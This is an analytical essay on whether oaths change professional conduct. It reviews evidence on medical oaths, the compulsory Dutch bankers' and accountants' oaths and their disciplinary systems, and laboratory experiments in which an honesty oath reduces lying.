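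Medical schools tend to call their oaths Hippocratic even when they don't use the original text. In a 1993 survey that Gamble and colleagues review, 74 schools said they used the Hippocratic Oath, but only one used the original. Most modern oaths omit the original's specific prohibitions. Of 141 US oaths in use in 2000, one explicitly prohibited abortion, four urged physicians to avoid sexual relationships with patients and 25 prohibited assisted suicide, according to American Medical News (2006).

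### Why the oath no longer sorts graduates

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a medical school, and half of them would make good doctors. The school admits 400, including 300 who would make good doctors. Examinations later remove 5 of those 300 and 35 of the other 100. Of the 360 who graduate, 295 will be good doctors, or 82%. If all 360 then swear an oath, the share of good doctors among those who swore it is still 82%, so knowing that a doctor took the oath gives a patient no information beyond the degree.

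By the time graduates swear an oath, admissions committees and examiners have done most of the selection. Licensing bodies then decide who may practise and can later withdraw a licence. An oath taken at a white coat ceremony is even weaker evidence of skill, because many students swear it before they have learned any medicine.

Patients could still learn something from the oath if less committed students refused to swear it, but those students have little reason to refuse. The discomfort of making an insincere promise is small compared with the value of a place that many others wanted or a degree that took years to earn. In the UK in 2017, 19 of the 27 schools that answered Green's survey required an oath, and three more invited graduates to say one. At Queen's University Belfast, graduates who miss the ceremony recite the oath later in front of a senior academic. At Swansea, two students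 read it out and the whole year answers together. Someone who kept quiet there would probably go unnoticed, so patients would learn nothing even if a student refused.

Schools have also made the oath easier to accept by letting students choose or write it. BioEdge's *Promises to keep* (2025) reports that 14.9% of US and Canadian schools used only student-written oaths in 2014 and 2015, whereas none had used one in 1989. A class is unlikely to write a promise that many of its members could not make, but it may write one that troubles a few. The Wall Street Journal's *Med Schools Are Over Their Politics Fever* (2026) reports that students at the University of Minnesota promised in 2022 to "honor all indigenous ways of healing" that Western medicine had marginalised. Such an oath would separate students by their politics, if it separated them at all, because a student might object to it and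 still be an excellent doctor, just as a Greek physician might have objected to the clause on abortion.

British doctors differ in what oath they took, if any, mostly because their medical schools differ. A patient who learns that a doctor never swore an oath may therefore learn only where the doctor studied. Cambridge, for example, told Green that it did not consider an oath appropriate, and had its graduates affirm the duties of a doctor set out by the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors.

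Breaking the oath carries no explicit penalty, as Meskó and Spiegel (2022) observe in *A Revised Hippocratic Oath for the Era of Digital Health*. The General Medical Council judges doctors by its own code, *Good Medical Practice*, which covers them whether or not they have sworn an oath, so a doctor who seduces a patient risks the same punishment either way.

### What doctors and patients believe about it

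*The impact of medical school oaths and other professional codes of ethics* (Antiel, Curlin and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 1,032 practising US physicians. According to American Medical News' *Medical oaths less of a moral compass for physicians* (2011), nearly 80% had taken part in an oath ceremony at medical school, and 26% said the oath strongly influenced their practice. More than 90% named their own sense of right and wrong as a source of ethical guidance, and 16% named the American Medical Association's code. Curlin concluded that the oath is "just something that happens" for most physicians.

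Crawshaw and colleagues cite the same survey with somewhat different figures. They report that 97% had taken an oath and that, besides the 26% who said it influenced them "a lot", another 37% said "somewhat". That would mean a majority saw some influence, which is a less dismal result. Both sets of figures rely on physicians' judgments about what caused their own behaviour, often made decades after the ceremony, and people are not especially good at such judgments.

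Older doctors may value the oath more than younger ones, though the evidence conflicts. Meskó and Spiegel cite a 2016 poll of nearly 3,000 physicians and students by the medical website Medscape. In it, 39% of respondents under 34 found the oath still meaningful, compared with 70% of those aged 65 and over. Doctors may value the oath more as they age, or each generation may value it less than the one before, and a single poll cannot show which. *Analyzing the Semantic Space of the Hippocratic Oath*, by contrast, reports that the youngest generation of physicians rated it very highly.

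British patients seem to assume that their doctors have taken the Hippocratic Oath. Green (2024) surveyed 106 adults online for *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023*. 88% thought their regular doctor had taken the oath, and 86% thought the same of the last hospital doctor they had seen. When respondents chose the important parts of the original text, they picked the fact that doctors swear it (62%) slightly more often than the promise not to harm patients (58%). The sample was small, and respondents had a copy of the oath in front of them, which may have encouraged some to say their doctors had taken it.

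Nobody knows how many practising UK doctors have sworn an oath. The General Medical Council told Green that it has no data on whether any doctor has sworn, and an oath is not a condition of a licence. In 2017, 70% of responding medical schools required one, but that figure is a poor guide to doctors already in practice. Many of them graduated when oaths were less common (Green puts the share of schools using one in 1997 at half), and others trained abroad.

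If patients believe that nearly every doctor has sworn an oath, a doctor gains nothing with them by swearing one. The premium that sworn healers earned in the earlier invented example disappears, because patients give unsworn doctors the same credit. Unsworn doctors benefit from the reputation of colleagues who swear and keep their word. A medical school could drop its oath without its graduates' future patients noticing.

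That would be alarming if the oath were patients' main protection. But licensing and discipline apply to every doctor, so patients may be trusting roughly the right people, though partly for the wrong reason. The oath may not even be why they trust doctors. In the laboratory experiment by Kingsuwankul and colleagues, knowing that someone had signed an oath was neither necessary nor sufficient for other players to trust them, and less informed players relied on experience. Patients may likewise trust doctors because their own doctors have treated them well, and then assume that an oath contributed.

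This kind of belief can also hurt doctors. About a fifth of Green's respondents thought doctors had forgotten their oath during the Covid-19 lockdowns, and some complained that they could not get an in-person appointment. But some doctors had never taken an oath, and the oaths that others took probably did not mention appointments.

### How sworn doctors behave

Between November 2003 and June 2004, Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues asked 1,662 US physicians about their views on professional duties and their own conduct. According to the Commonwealth Fund's summary, 96% agreed that physicians should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45% of those who had known of such a colleague in the previous three years had failed to report one at least once. Similarly, 93% agreed that physicians should report all medical errors, but 46% of those who knew of an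 error had failed to report one at least once.

These are serious lapses, because a colleague is often the only person who can recognise bad treatment. If colleagues stay silent, exposure is less likely and a doctor risks less by breaking a promise. A physician who reported four colleagues and overlooked a fifth would count as having failed, so the 45% figure is not the share of bad doctors who went unreported.

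It is not clear that the oath should have made physicians speak up about their colleagues. The 1948 Declaration of Geneva included the pledge "My colleagues will be my brothers", which could equally be a reason to keep quiet. Confidentiality is a fairer test, because it appears in nearly every modern oath. In Campbell's survey, 11% of physicians admitted to having breached it. Fewer than 1% said they had told a patient something untrue. A quarter said they would send patients to a clinic they had invested in without mentioning the investment, although 96% had agreed that duty to patients outweighs financial concerns.

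Only 77% of the physicians agreed that they should sit recertification examinations throughout their careers, the lowest support for any statement in the survey. These examinations would catch doctors whose knowledge was out of date.

Other research also suggests that doctors respond to more than their professed duty. In a 2008 study of US states that changed their malpractice laws, Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found that doctors performed fewer unnecessary and harmful procedures during childbirth after reforms that tied their liability more closely to their own actions. But Jonathan Kolstad found that surgeons would give up some profit to provide better care once they could see reports on their own performance. Neither study isolates the effect of an oath. Where nearly every doctor has sworn one, there are too few unsworn doctors for comparison, and misconduct among sworn doctors shows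 only that the oath is not enough to prevent it.

### Reminding medical students of the oath

Researchers can create the missing comparison group by showing the oath to some people and not to others. Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter (2014), in *Professional norms and physician behavior*, did this online with 132 medical students in Munich. German doctors no longer have to swear an oath to get a licence. All the students filled in a questionnaire. For 37 of them, chosen at random, it also included the Declaration of Geneva and a question about how important the Hippocratic Oath should be for physicians today.

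The students then played twelve games for small sums of money. In each game they chose how many units of a good, from 0 to 10, to give to another student, Amnesty International or a children's hospice. In the first four games, each unit cost the student one token. Students who had not seen the oath gave 33% of the maximum on average, and those who had seen it gave 48%.

The oath increased giving more when giving was more wasteful. When the receiver got two tokens for each one the student gave up, the oath raised the average gift from 4.07 units to 5.08. When the receiver got only half a token, the average rose from 2.47 to 4.49. The oath seems to have made students care more about the receiver and less about whether the gift was good value.

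In the other eight games, three other players, who stood in for taxpayers or people with health insurance, paid the cost. Students who had seen the oath were more generous in these games too, by about 25% on average. In one game, each unit gave the student 1 token and the receiver 0.3, and took 1 token from each of the three payers. The average was 4.14 units without the oath and 6.08 with it. The increase gave the receiver about 0.6 tokens and cost the payers 5.8 tokens in total.

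It was also worth 1.9 tokens to the student. Kesternich and colleagues conclude that the oath shifts weight towards the patient and away from whoever pays, but a student who cared only about money would have made the same choice in this game. The first four games are better evidence of altruism, because students gave up their own tokens in them. In the last two, where students had no money at stake, the oath's effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

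The researchers suspect that the effect of the reminder was wearing off by then. The whole experiment took about fifteen minutes, so if they are right, the effect faded very quickly. However, none of the students swore anything, and swearing may have effects that reading does not. The extra question may also have hinted at what the researchers hoped to see. The other students read no comparable text, so another passage about kindness might have worked just as well.

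### Commitments about particular treatments

Trials with practising doctors have tested narrower promises. In a trial that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in 2014, randomly chosen clinicians at five clinics hung poster-sized letters in their examination rooms for twelve weeks. Each letter carried the clinician's photograph and signature and a commitment to avoid unnecessary antibiotics for infections such as colds. These clinicians' rate of inappropriate prescribing fell by nearly ten percentage points, to 33.7% (Medical Xpress, 2014), while the rate among clinicians without letters rose to 52.7% (USC Schaeffer Center).

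A gap of 19 points is very large for a posted letter, but about half of it came from the rise in the comparison group, and the final figures rest on only 235 patients. The letter was also in view whenever the doctor made the decision, and patients could read it. It may have served as a reminder, put the doctor's reputation at stake, or made patients less likely to ask for antibiotics.

A larger trial by Jeffrey Kullgren and colleagues, published in 2024, had a more modest result. The Lown Institute's *"Nudging" doctors to reduce overuse* explains that 81 primary care clinicians were invited to make a non-binding written commitment to three recommendations for older patients, such as avoiding sedatives for insomnia. Eight clinics began the programme at different times, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Patients received one of the discouraged treatments in 20.5% of patient-months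 before the programme and 16.0% after it started. After adjustments, the odds fell by 21%, with a margin of error from 3% to 35%. The programme combined the commitment with other measures, so the written promise may account for only part of the reduction.

Both trials suggest that doctors can change their treatment decisions after making a public or written promise. But these promises were recent and named the treatment to avoid. The pledge "The health of my patient will be my first consideration" does not specify whether to prescribe an antibiotic for a cough, and a doctor could even cite it as a reason to prescribe one as a precaution.

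### Whether a ceremony forms a doctor over years

Defenders of medical oaths can reply that this evidence is mostly about the short term. They can argue that a ceremony is one step in the long process of becoming a doctor and shouldn't be expected to work like a brief reminder. In *Medical commencement oaths*, the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino granted that for many doctors the oath may be a "shard of a fractured ancient image", but he thought enough of the image survived to remind them that medicine is more than a business.

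On this view, the physicians in Antiel's survey may have underrated the oath. Over 90% of them relied on their own sense of right and wrong, but they may not know how much of it they acquired in medical school. The oath may also influence students before they swear it, which a comparison of students just before and just after the ceremony would miss. A teacher at Cardiff told Green that the school used the prospect of swearing to shape how final-year students thought about patients.

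Students describe such ceremonies as important. *Learning Language, Un/Learning Empathy in Medical School* includes a first-hand account of reciting lines from Lasagna's oath in San Francisco and feeling awe at the profession. In *Becoming a doctor*, an interview study, the white coat is a badge of membership, and one student said that wearing it around the hospital felt like a dream come true. But this early awe may not last, and the coat may matter more than the words of the oath. Crawshaw and colleagues note that students have criticised traditional oaths for doing too little to form a professional identity. Attema et al. (2021) found surprisingly little direct evidence on how physicians' altruism develops over time.

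The defenders' claim is testable. The University of East Anglia introduced its oath in 2015, at its students' suggestion. A difference-in-differences study could compare the disciplinary records of its graduates before and after that year with those of graduates from schools that made no such change. It would detect a gradual effect on character even if the doctors were unaware of it. Researchers would need only each doctor's school and year of graduation, not a register of who had sworn. However, serious disciplinary cases are rare, so the study would probably have to cover many schools and follow their graduates for decades.

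## Compulsory oaths for Dutch bankers and accountants

Researchers can measure the effect of an oath better under Dutch rules than in medical schools. Since 2015 every bank employee in the Netherlands has had to swear one, and a 2016 rule required the same of registered accountants. Because the oaths are compulsory, self-selection can't explain a change in conduct, but other events could, and much else was changing at Dutch banks after the financial crisis. The accountants' oath is easier to study because only some company finance chiefs were accountants and had to swear it, so researchers can compare them with others in the same job.

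### An oath to restore trust

*Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of the bankers' disciplinary system, cites a survey in which Dutch consumers' trust in financial institutions fell from 53% in 2009 to 26% in 2014. In 2009, a committee set up by the banks' association recommended that bank directors make a moral declaration. The association adopted the idea in 2010, the law extended it to all board members in 2013, and from 2015 it covered everyone who worked at a bank.

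The committee had questioned bankers' morals as well as their judgment. In November 2014, weeks before ordinary employees had to start taking the oath, the economists Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal published an experiment that seemed to support the doubts about morals. They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with $20 at stake on each toss. Some employees first answered questions about their work at the bank, and the others answered questions about everyday matters. Those asked about everyday matters reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting, while those asked about their work reported winning 58.2%. The economists found no such increase among people from other industries. They blamed the norms of the banking business and mentioned a professional oath as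 a possible remedy.

The result does not seem to hold for bankers in general. Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with several hundred bankers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific, and reported in 2019 that thinking about their profession had not made these bankers significantly more dishonest. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with something to hide are the most likely to refuse to take part. That objection is reasonable, but the original experiment covered only one bank, which had also agreed to take part. Banking culture may encourage dishonesty at some banks but not others.

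The Dutch oath has eight promises. In six of them, the employee swears to work ethically and with care, to obey the laws and codes that apply, to keep confidences, not to abuse knowledge, to act openly, and to try to maintain trust in the financial sector. The other two require the employee to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, and to make the customer's interests central when doing so. This leaves much to the banker's judgment, as the Greek oath left the choice of treatment to the physician. A banker who sells an expensive loan could say that he had to consider shareholders' interests as well.

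Employees swear the oath at a ceremony their employer arranges, and sign the text. They can end with "So help me God" or with a secular promise, so atheists have no special reason to object. The law requires banks to make sure that everyone with an employment contract swears, so anyone who refused would in effect have to work elsewhere. Customers therefore can't infer anything from a banker's oath except that the banker works at a bank.

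### What the disciplinary body punishes

Since April 2015, banks have also had to place their employees under an independent disciplinary body, the Foundation for Banking Ethics Enforcement. The Dutch banks' association, NVB, told customers that they could report any employee who broke the code of conduct attached to the oath. The foundation's general director examines each report and can reject it, drop the case, offer a settlement or bring a complaint before a disciplinary committee.

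From 2015 to 2023 the foundation received 1,296 reports. Customers and other outsiders made 905 of them, including about 220 in 2018 after news that a bank had paid a criminal fine over money-laundering rules. Banks made the other 391, but Herregodts and colleagues found that these accounted for 95% of the complaints that arose from reports. The general director rejected most of the outsiders' reports at the first stage.

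The committee issued 214 rulings in this period. In 76 of them, employees had copied customers' signatures, and the committee upheld the complaints and imposed bans on working in banking. Herregodts and colleagues set these linked cases aside to avoid distorting the results, and counted 141 other published rulings, slightly more than the foundation's annual reports imply. The committee upheld the complaint at least partly in 131 of the 141. It imposed 101 bans of two weeks to three years, and suspended 12 of them wholly or in part. It also issued 17 reprimands and 6 fines, the largest €12,500. Another 54 cases ended in a settlement, usually a reprimand or a fine of a few hundred euros.

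Few of these cases involved conduct that only an oath would forbid. In 42 of the 141 rulings, the employee had allegedly looked up customers' accounts without a business reason. Others had moved money to their own accounts or claimed travel expenses for journeys they never made. A bank can discover such conduct from its own records. Advice that favours the bank is much harder to detect, because the customer often cannot recognise it and the bank has profited from it. The chair of the committee told the researchers that the system was created to examine whether employees put customers or the bank first, and that it almost never receives such cases.

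Three linked rulings from 2022 were among the exceptions. They concerned a pay proposal for a bank's chief executive, in which the employees had allegedly failed to make the moral assessment the oath demands. But some of the bankers Herregodts and colleagues interviewed did not want the committee to judge policy at all. They thought regulators already did that, and that discipline was useful mainly for keeping people who had misbehaved out of the industry.

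The discipline attached to the oath removes some people from banking, although the oath does not sort them when they enter. In 114 of the 141 rulings, the employee no longer worked at the bank where the conduct took place. Without a ban, someone dismissed by one bank could apply to another, but banks can now check a register of sanctions before they hire. However, the committee imposed fewer than 200 bans in almost nine years, in a workforce of about 69,000.

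Banks also differ greatly in how often they report their employees. Of the four largest, one made 215 reports and another made 5. Even if the second bank is smaller or has better employees, that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The general director receives no list of the cases that banks settle internally, so a bank can largely avoid the system by not reporting anyone.

Even the most prominent investigation, into whether former ING chief executive Ralph Hamers had broken the oath, ended without a result. The newspaper De Telegraaf reported in February 2022 that the foundation had reluctantly closed it. When members of the Dutch lower house asked the finance minister about the case, the minister stressed that investigators need access to the relevant documents (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

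By the autumn of 2026 the foundation had decided to end its agreement with the banks' association. According to the Dutch tax news site TaxLive, the foundation says it is leaving because banks frustrate every improvement to the system. A spokesperson for the association answered that banks can develop a disciplinary system themselves. The law that Herregodts and colleagues describe requires an independent outside body to run such a system, so the banks would still need to find one.

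### Asking bankers about their oath

Disciplinary records reveal little about ordinary advice, so Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) studied it directly in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 51 professional auditors posed as customers at 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each asked about a loan for an €8,000 car and mentioned having €12,000 in savings with no particular plans for it.

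The sensible advice was to use the savings. A Dutch institute for household finance recommended that someone in this position keep €3,800 in reserve, which left €8,200, just enough for the car. The loan would have carried fees and a much higher interest rate than the savings earned. Dutch advisers have not been allowed to receive commissions since 2013, but selling a loan could still help them meet a target or advance their career.

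The researchers randomly assigned the branches to three groups of 67. In the control group, the auditor just explained the situation. In the second group, the auditor first said they had heard that every bank employee takes an oath, and asked what it was for. In the third group, the auditor said that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than about clients, and asked how this bank protected its clients' interests. Every auditor visited branches in all three groups, and none knew the purpose of the study.

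After each visit, the auditor rated from 0 to 6 how strongly the adviser had recommended the loan, and gave a separate rating for using the savings. Weitzel and Kirchler counted an adviser as favouring the loan if the loan's rating was higher, and as neutral if the ratings were equal. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of visits.

| What the customer asked first | Adviser favoured the loan | Neutral | Adviser favoured savings |
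|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 (46.3%) | 3 (4.5%) | 33 (49.3%) |
| What the oath is for | 20 (29.9%) | 12 (17.9%) | 35 (52.2%) |
| How the bank protects clients | 24 (35.8%) | 8 (11.9%) | 35 (52.2%) |

Asking about the oath reduced the share of advisers who favoured the loan by 16.4 percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap (p = 0.036), but with only 67 visits per group, a rough calculation suggests the true reduction could be anything from almost zero to about 33 points.

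Most of the change was towards neutral advice. After the question about the oath, 11 fewer advisers favoured the loan, but only 2 more favoured savings. Weitzel and Kirchler found no significant change in how much more strongly, on average, advisers recommended one option than the other. A customer is better off with a neutral adviser than with one who pushes a loan, but may still take out a loan they don't need.

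The question about clients' interests did not have a statistically significant effect. Weitzel and Kirchler conclude that mentioning the oath does more than make advisers think about customers. Their evidence is thin, because the results for the two questions differ by only four visits, and the same number of advisers favoured savings after each. Advisers also reacted more strongly to the question about the oath, averaging 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 2.9 for the other question. The oath question may simply have surprised them more.

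Every adviser in the study, including those in the control group, had sworn the oath, so the experiment could measure only the effect of reminding them of it. The results would look the same whether 46% or 60% of advisers would have favoured the loan had they never sworn. Even after swearing, almost half of the control group recommended a loan over the customer's own savings.

The question could also have worked without appealing to advisers' consciences. In a 2021 version of the paper, Weitzel and Kirchler acknowledged that an adviser might think a customer who asks about the oath is more likely to file a complaint. They considered the risk of discipline negligible, since by their count the foundation had made only 21 to 24 rulings a year in 2018 and 2019. But advisers may not know how rare rulings are, and the prospect of a complaint to their manager could be enough to influence them. The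 question may also have made the customer seem well informed. In an earlier audit study by Andreas Oehler and Daniel Kohlert, customers who appeared more sophisticated received better advice.

A reminder minutes before a decision may work even when earlier training does not. Weitzel and Kirchler cite a study that also used someone posing as a customer and found that an ethics training programme at a Dutch bank had no effect on advice. This fits the Munich experiment with medical students, in which the effect of reading an oath seemed to wear off within minutes.

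Before releasing the results, Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 specialists, mostly at Dutch regulators and ministries, to predict the average ratings, with a chance of winning €25 for accuracy. The specialists expected the question about the oath to move the average by 1.5 points away from the loan and towards savings, but it moved by only 0.2. They expected nearly as large a shift from the question about clients' interests. A sample of 502 working people, who stood in for customers, predicted a shift of 0.6 points after the question about the oath.

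The paper also reports that the specialists expected 63.1% of advisers in the control group to favour the loan, compared with the actual 46.3%. That comparison is misleading because the specialists predicted average ratings, and 63.1% is the share of specialists who thought the loan's average would be higher. A specialist could predict this while expecting only a bare majority of advisers, or even a minority with strong views, to favour the loan. The average ratings are a better guide, and they support the same conclusion about regulators' optimism.

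Customers could give their own advisers this reminder, but many do not know the oath exists. In the Dutch survey by Kingsuwankul and colleagues, people who had a financial adviser were no more likely to know of it than people without one. About 18% of respondents trusted bankers, while 69% thought people in general could be trusted. Those who knew of the oath were more likely to trust bankers, but this may be because people who already think well of banks pay more attention to what banks do.

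To measure the oath's effect, researchers would have needed unsworn advisers for comparison, and by 2019 Dutch banks had none. Belgium offered a better opportunity. Its compulsory oath has applied to bank leaders since early 2025 and to other bankers only since the summer of 2026, according to VFB, a Flemish investors' association. FSMA's *De bankierseed treedt weldra in werking* (2026), a newsletter from the Belgian financial regulator, gives 15 July 2026 as the date for people who work at banks' independent agents. Researchers could have sent mystery shoppers to Belgian branches before and after that summer to compare advice from unsworn and sworn staff. But the Belgian oath also came with discipline, so this comparison would not have separated the effect of the promise from the effect of the discipline.

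A comparison with Dutch insurers could help separate the effect of the oath from that of personal discipline. Insurance employees must also take an oath, but the insurers' disciplinary system deals with companies rather than individuals. If sworn bank employees behaved better than sworn insurance employees in similar jobs, the threat of personal discipline would be one possible reason.

### The accountants' oath

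The accountants' oath also followed a series of scandals. According to Welch (2022), in *CEO Oath and Corporate Misconduct*, the Dutch parliament debated accountancy in spring 2014, and the finance minister gave the profession five months to produce a reform plan. That year the financial markets regulator judged 45% of the audits it had reviewed to be inadequate. The profession proposed 53 measures, beginning with an oath.

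In May 2016 the accountants' professional body required all active members to swear an oath by May 2017. Each accountant acknowledges a duty to act in the public interest and promises to be sceptical, honest, objective, competent and discreet, to obey the law, and to avoid bringing the profession into disrepute. Accountants swear the oath once, typically at a large meeting, and could lose their licence if they refuse.

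Unlike the bankers' oath, the accountants' oath did not come with a new disciplinary system. Accountants already had the same duties and faced the same penalties for breaching them, so fear of new penalties cannot explain any effect the oath had on their conduct. Frank Hartmann of the Rotterdam School of Management doubted that it would change anything. In RSM's *Beroepseed voor accountants lijkt voornamelijk symboliek* ("Professional oath for accountants seems mostly symbolic"), he argued that pressure often leads accountants to act unethically without meaning to, which a promise to be honest does little to prevent.

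Heese, Pérez Cavazos and Peter (2023) note in *When Executives Pledge Integrity* that the oath requirement, which was meant to improve auditing, also applied to accountants who had left auditing to run companies' finances but still held the qualification. Finance chiefs with other backgrounds did not have to swear. Neither group could have foreseen the oath when choosing a degree, so that choice did not depend on their willingness to swear.

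The researchers matched 7,579 Dutch chief executives and finance chiefs against the register of accountants. The oath was compulsory for 84 finance chiefs and 40 chief executives at 120 companies, which the researchers compared with 717 other companies. All but 47 of the 837 companies were private. The data covered the three years before the rule and the three years after it.

The researchers looked for earnings management, which means making profits look better than they would under neutral accounting or normal business decisions. A company can do this through its accounting, for instance by assuming that nearly all its customers will pay their bills. Researchers cannot observe such assumptions directly, so they use a company's sales and assets to estimate how much of its reported profit should consist of income not yet received in cash and similar adjustments. They treat any unexplained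 excess as a sign of manipulation. A company can also raise this year's profit through its operations, for example by putting off maintenance or cutting advertising, which is usually legal but can damage the business later.

Both kinds of earnings management fell at the companies whose executives had to swear the oath, relative to the others. Pérez-Cavazos (2022), in a conference presentation, reported that the accounting measure fell by about 0.16 standard deviations. The two measures of operational manipulation, based on production costs and discretionary spending, fell by about 0.12 and 0.13. These effects are modest. If the accounting measure followed a bell curve, a company in the middle would move to about the 44th percentile. An index of how likely a company is to have misstated its accounts fell by about 5.5% where the finance chief had to swear the oath.

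Rady School of Management's *Financial Integrity Oaths Reduce Corporate Corruption* (2023) makes the effect sound larger. It reports that about 80% of companies with a sworn finance chief reduced accounting manipulation by more than 20% and operational manipulation by more than 15%. But it does not give the comparable share for companies whose finance chiefs had not taken the oath, so the 80% figure does not show that the oath caused the reductions.

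The fall in both measures is still informative because executives who worry only about getting caught might stop bending the accounts and cut the advertising budget instead. The researchers found no sign of this, which they take as evidence that the oath led finance chiefs to respect the spirit of the rules. They found no effect at companies where only the chief executive had sworn, which makes sense because chief executives seldom prepare the accounts. But with just 40 sworn chief executives in the sample, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

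### Would the two groups have moved alike?

The method assumes that, without the oath, the two groups of companies would have changed by the same amount. The result would be biased if something besides the oath made accountants more careful after 2016, but not if accountants were always more careful than other finance chiefs, because the method compares changes.

Pérez-Cavazos presented several tests of this. The researchers randomly reassigned the accountants to companies in their data to check whether the method would find effects that were not there. They also found no change among Belgian executives with accounting backgrounds, who had not sworn the Dutch oath, which makes it unlikely that accountants across the region were becoming more careful for some shared reason. The result also held when they compared similar companies, and when they left out public companies, which had to follow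 a new Dutch governance code from 2016.

Welch, who discussed the study at the same conference, was not convinced. The oath was one of 53 measures, and the profession had three or four years to put some of them into effect. Dutch accountants were also under public attack at the time. A finance chief who identified as an accountant may have followed these reforms closely and wanted to help repair the profession's reputation, while one with an engineering degree may have barely noticed. Belgian accountants experienced none of this, so the Belgian test cannot rule out this explanation. The tests on private companies cannot rule it out either, because accountants at those companies had seen the same news coverage.

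The researchers also compared sworn finance chiefs with people who had similar training but did not have to swear, such as accountants whose registration was inactive, and the effect remained. This comes closer to answering Welch, but he says the unsworn group contained only three inactive accountants and 15 people with a "business background", a description that would fit almost any senior executive.

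In the study's defence, many of the reforms concerned audits, which finance chiefs at manufacturers do not perform. It is not obvious why better audit procedures would have made accountants in industry more careful but not their colleagues. The companies' auditors also had to swear the oath, but they checked the accounts of both groups. If sworn auditors became stricter with everyone, the comparison would leave out that improvement and understate the oath's overall effect.

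Timing could help test Welch's explanation. The parliamentary debate and the reform plan came in 2014, but nobody had to swear until 2016. If public criticism made accountants more careful, their companies should have begun to diverge from the others in 2014 or 2015. If they diverged only after the accountants swore, criticism is a less likely cause, though reforms that took effect in 2016 or later could still explain the difference. The date each accountant swore would be even more useful, because accountants had about a year to take the oath. An improvement that followed each person's own oath would be hard to attribute to a reform that affected everyone at once.

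Welch also asked whether any accountants had let their licences lapse to avoid the oath. A finance chief doesn't need an accountant's licence to keep the job, so he could decline the oath without changing careers, unlike a bank employee. If the least scrupulous accountants left the register and the study no longer counted them as sworn, the remaining group would look better even if the oath had changed no one. Few people seem likely to give up a hard-won qualification to avoid reciting a few sentences, but with 84 finance chiefs, a handful of departures could affect the result.

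The study is the best evidence from working life that a compulsory oath can change conduct, and it makes a small effect more likely than not. The Dutch accountants swore only once, and the study does not show how long such an effect lasts. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the data end three years after the rule took effect, and knowing how long the effect lasts would help regulators decide how often people should swear.

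### Australia's voluntary oath

Australia has had a voluntary Banking and Finance Oath since 2012. People in the industry sign it as individuals and promise, among other things, to speak out against wrongdoing. It ends with the words "my word is my bond". Herregodts and colleagues note that no disciplinary system enforces it.

Signers select themselves, so measuring the oath's effect requires their records from before they signed. If future signers already received fewer complaints than colleagues in the same job, the oath is sorting bankers by how they already behave. If the gap grew after they signed, the oath may also be changing their behaviour, although some people may sign just when they have decided to behave better for other reasons.

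The oath's obscurity might make it a more reliable sign of commitment. A banker whose customers have never heard of the oath gains nothing by signing it, so dishonest bankers have little reason to sign, and those who do sign may be mostly people who care about what it says. This would change if customers began to seek out signers, because dishonest bankers would then gain by signing too and would face no penalty for breaking their word. Employers could have the same effect even if customers took no interest. If a manager invites a whole team to sign, anyone who refuses will have to explain why, so most people will probably sign.

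## Honesty oaths in experiments

It is hard to tell how much an oath itself changes bankers' conduct, because Australian bankers choose whether to sign theirs and Dutch bankers who swear theirs also come under a disciplinary committee. In an experiment, researchers can ask randomly chosen participants to take an oath, give everyone a private chance to lie for money, and punish nobody. If those asked to swear lie less than the others, the promise is the most likely reason.

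Many of these experiments use a die. Participants roll it where nobody can see, report the number, and earn more for a higher one. Honest reports average about 3.5, so a large group that averages 4.2 must include liars, although researchers cannot tell who they are. In other experiments a computer supplies the number, which lets researchers identify each liar, but people cheat less when somebody could trace the lie to them.

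### An oath for future managers

Students graduating from Harvard Business School launched the MBA Oath, a voluntary promise to manage companies ethically, in 2009, after the financial crisis. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, report that people from more than 500 business programmes have signed it, though they date it to 2001, apparently by mistake. Because the oath is voluntary, the selection effect would bias any comparison of graduates who signed it with those who didn't. Jacquemet and colleagues knew of no formal test of whether such an oath affects future managers' integrity, so they ran one with a simpler promise to tell the truth.

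They recruited 130 students from a leading French business school as "senders" and paired each with another student. The sender saw the result of a computerised die roll and reported it to the partner, truthfully or not. The partner then picked a number. If it matched the roll, both earned 20 tokens, worth 30 cents each. If it didn't, the payment depended on the round. In one round the sender got 21 tokens and the partner 15, so a successful lie earned the sender 30 cents and cost the partner €1.50. In the other round both got 30 tokens, so a successful lie earned each of them an extra €3. Only the sender knew these amounts.

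Before the game, each sender in the oath sessions went alone into an office, where a researcher presented a form headed "Solemn oath". The researcher explained that signing was voluntary and would not affect the sender's earnings. All 63 signed. The other 67 senders visited the same office but saw no form.

Everyone signed, so the researchers could compare signers with the control group without a selection effect. If the 13 least honest students had refused, the 50 who signed would have looked more honest than the control group even if the oath had done nothing. But with no refusals, the oath could not separate more honest students from less honest ones. Refusals are rare in this kind of experiment, with about 95% of participants signing.

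Without the oath, about a third of senders told the lie that hurt their partner. Jacquemet and colleagues write that the oath reduced such lies by 70%, but this seems too high. Kingsuwankul and colleagues, who list the results of earlier oath experiments, give the rates as 32.8% without the oath and 14.3% with it, a reduction of 56%. This also fits the fall in the overall share of dishonest messages, from 56% to 41%. The rates for harmful lies correspond to 22 of 67 senders and 9 of 63. With so few senders, the true reduction could be anywhere between roughly 4 and 33 percentage points.

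The oath had less effect on the lie that helped both players. Without it, 79% of senders told this lie, and the 14% reduction under oath was small enough to be due to chance. Jacquemet and colleagues speculate that business students learn to admire "win-win" deals. A simpler explanation is that senders gained ten times as much from this lie as from the harmful one. But money probably doesn't explain the whole result, because in an earlier experiment with students of other subjects, the same kind of oath cut mutually helpful lies from 60% to about 37%. If managers really do differ from other people, an oath may do little to stop them from misleading a customer when they believe the deal is good for both sides.

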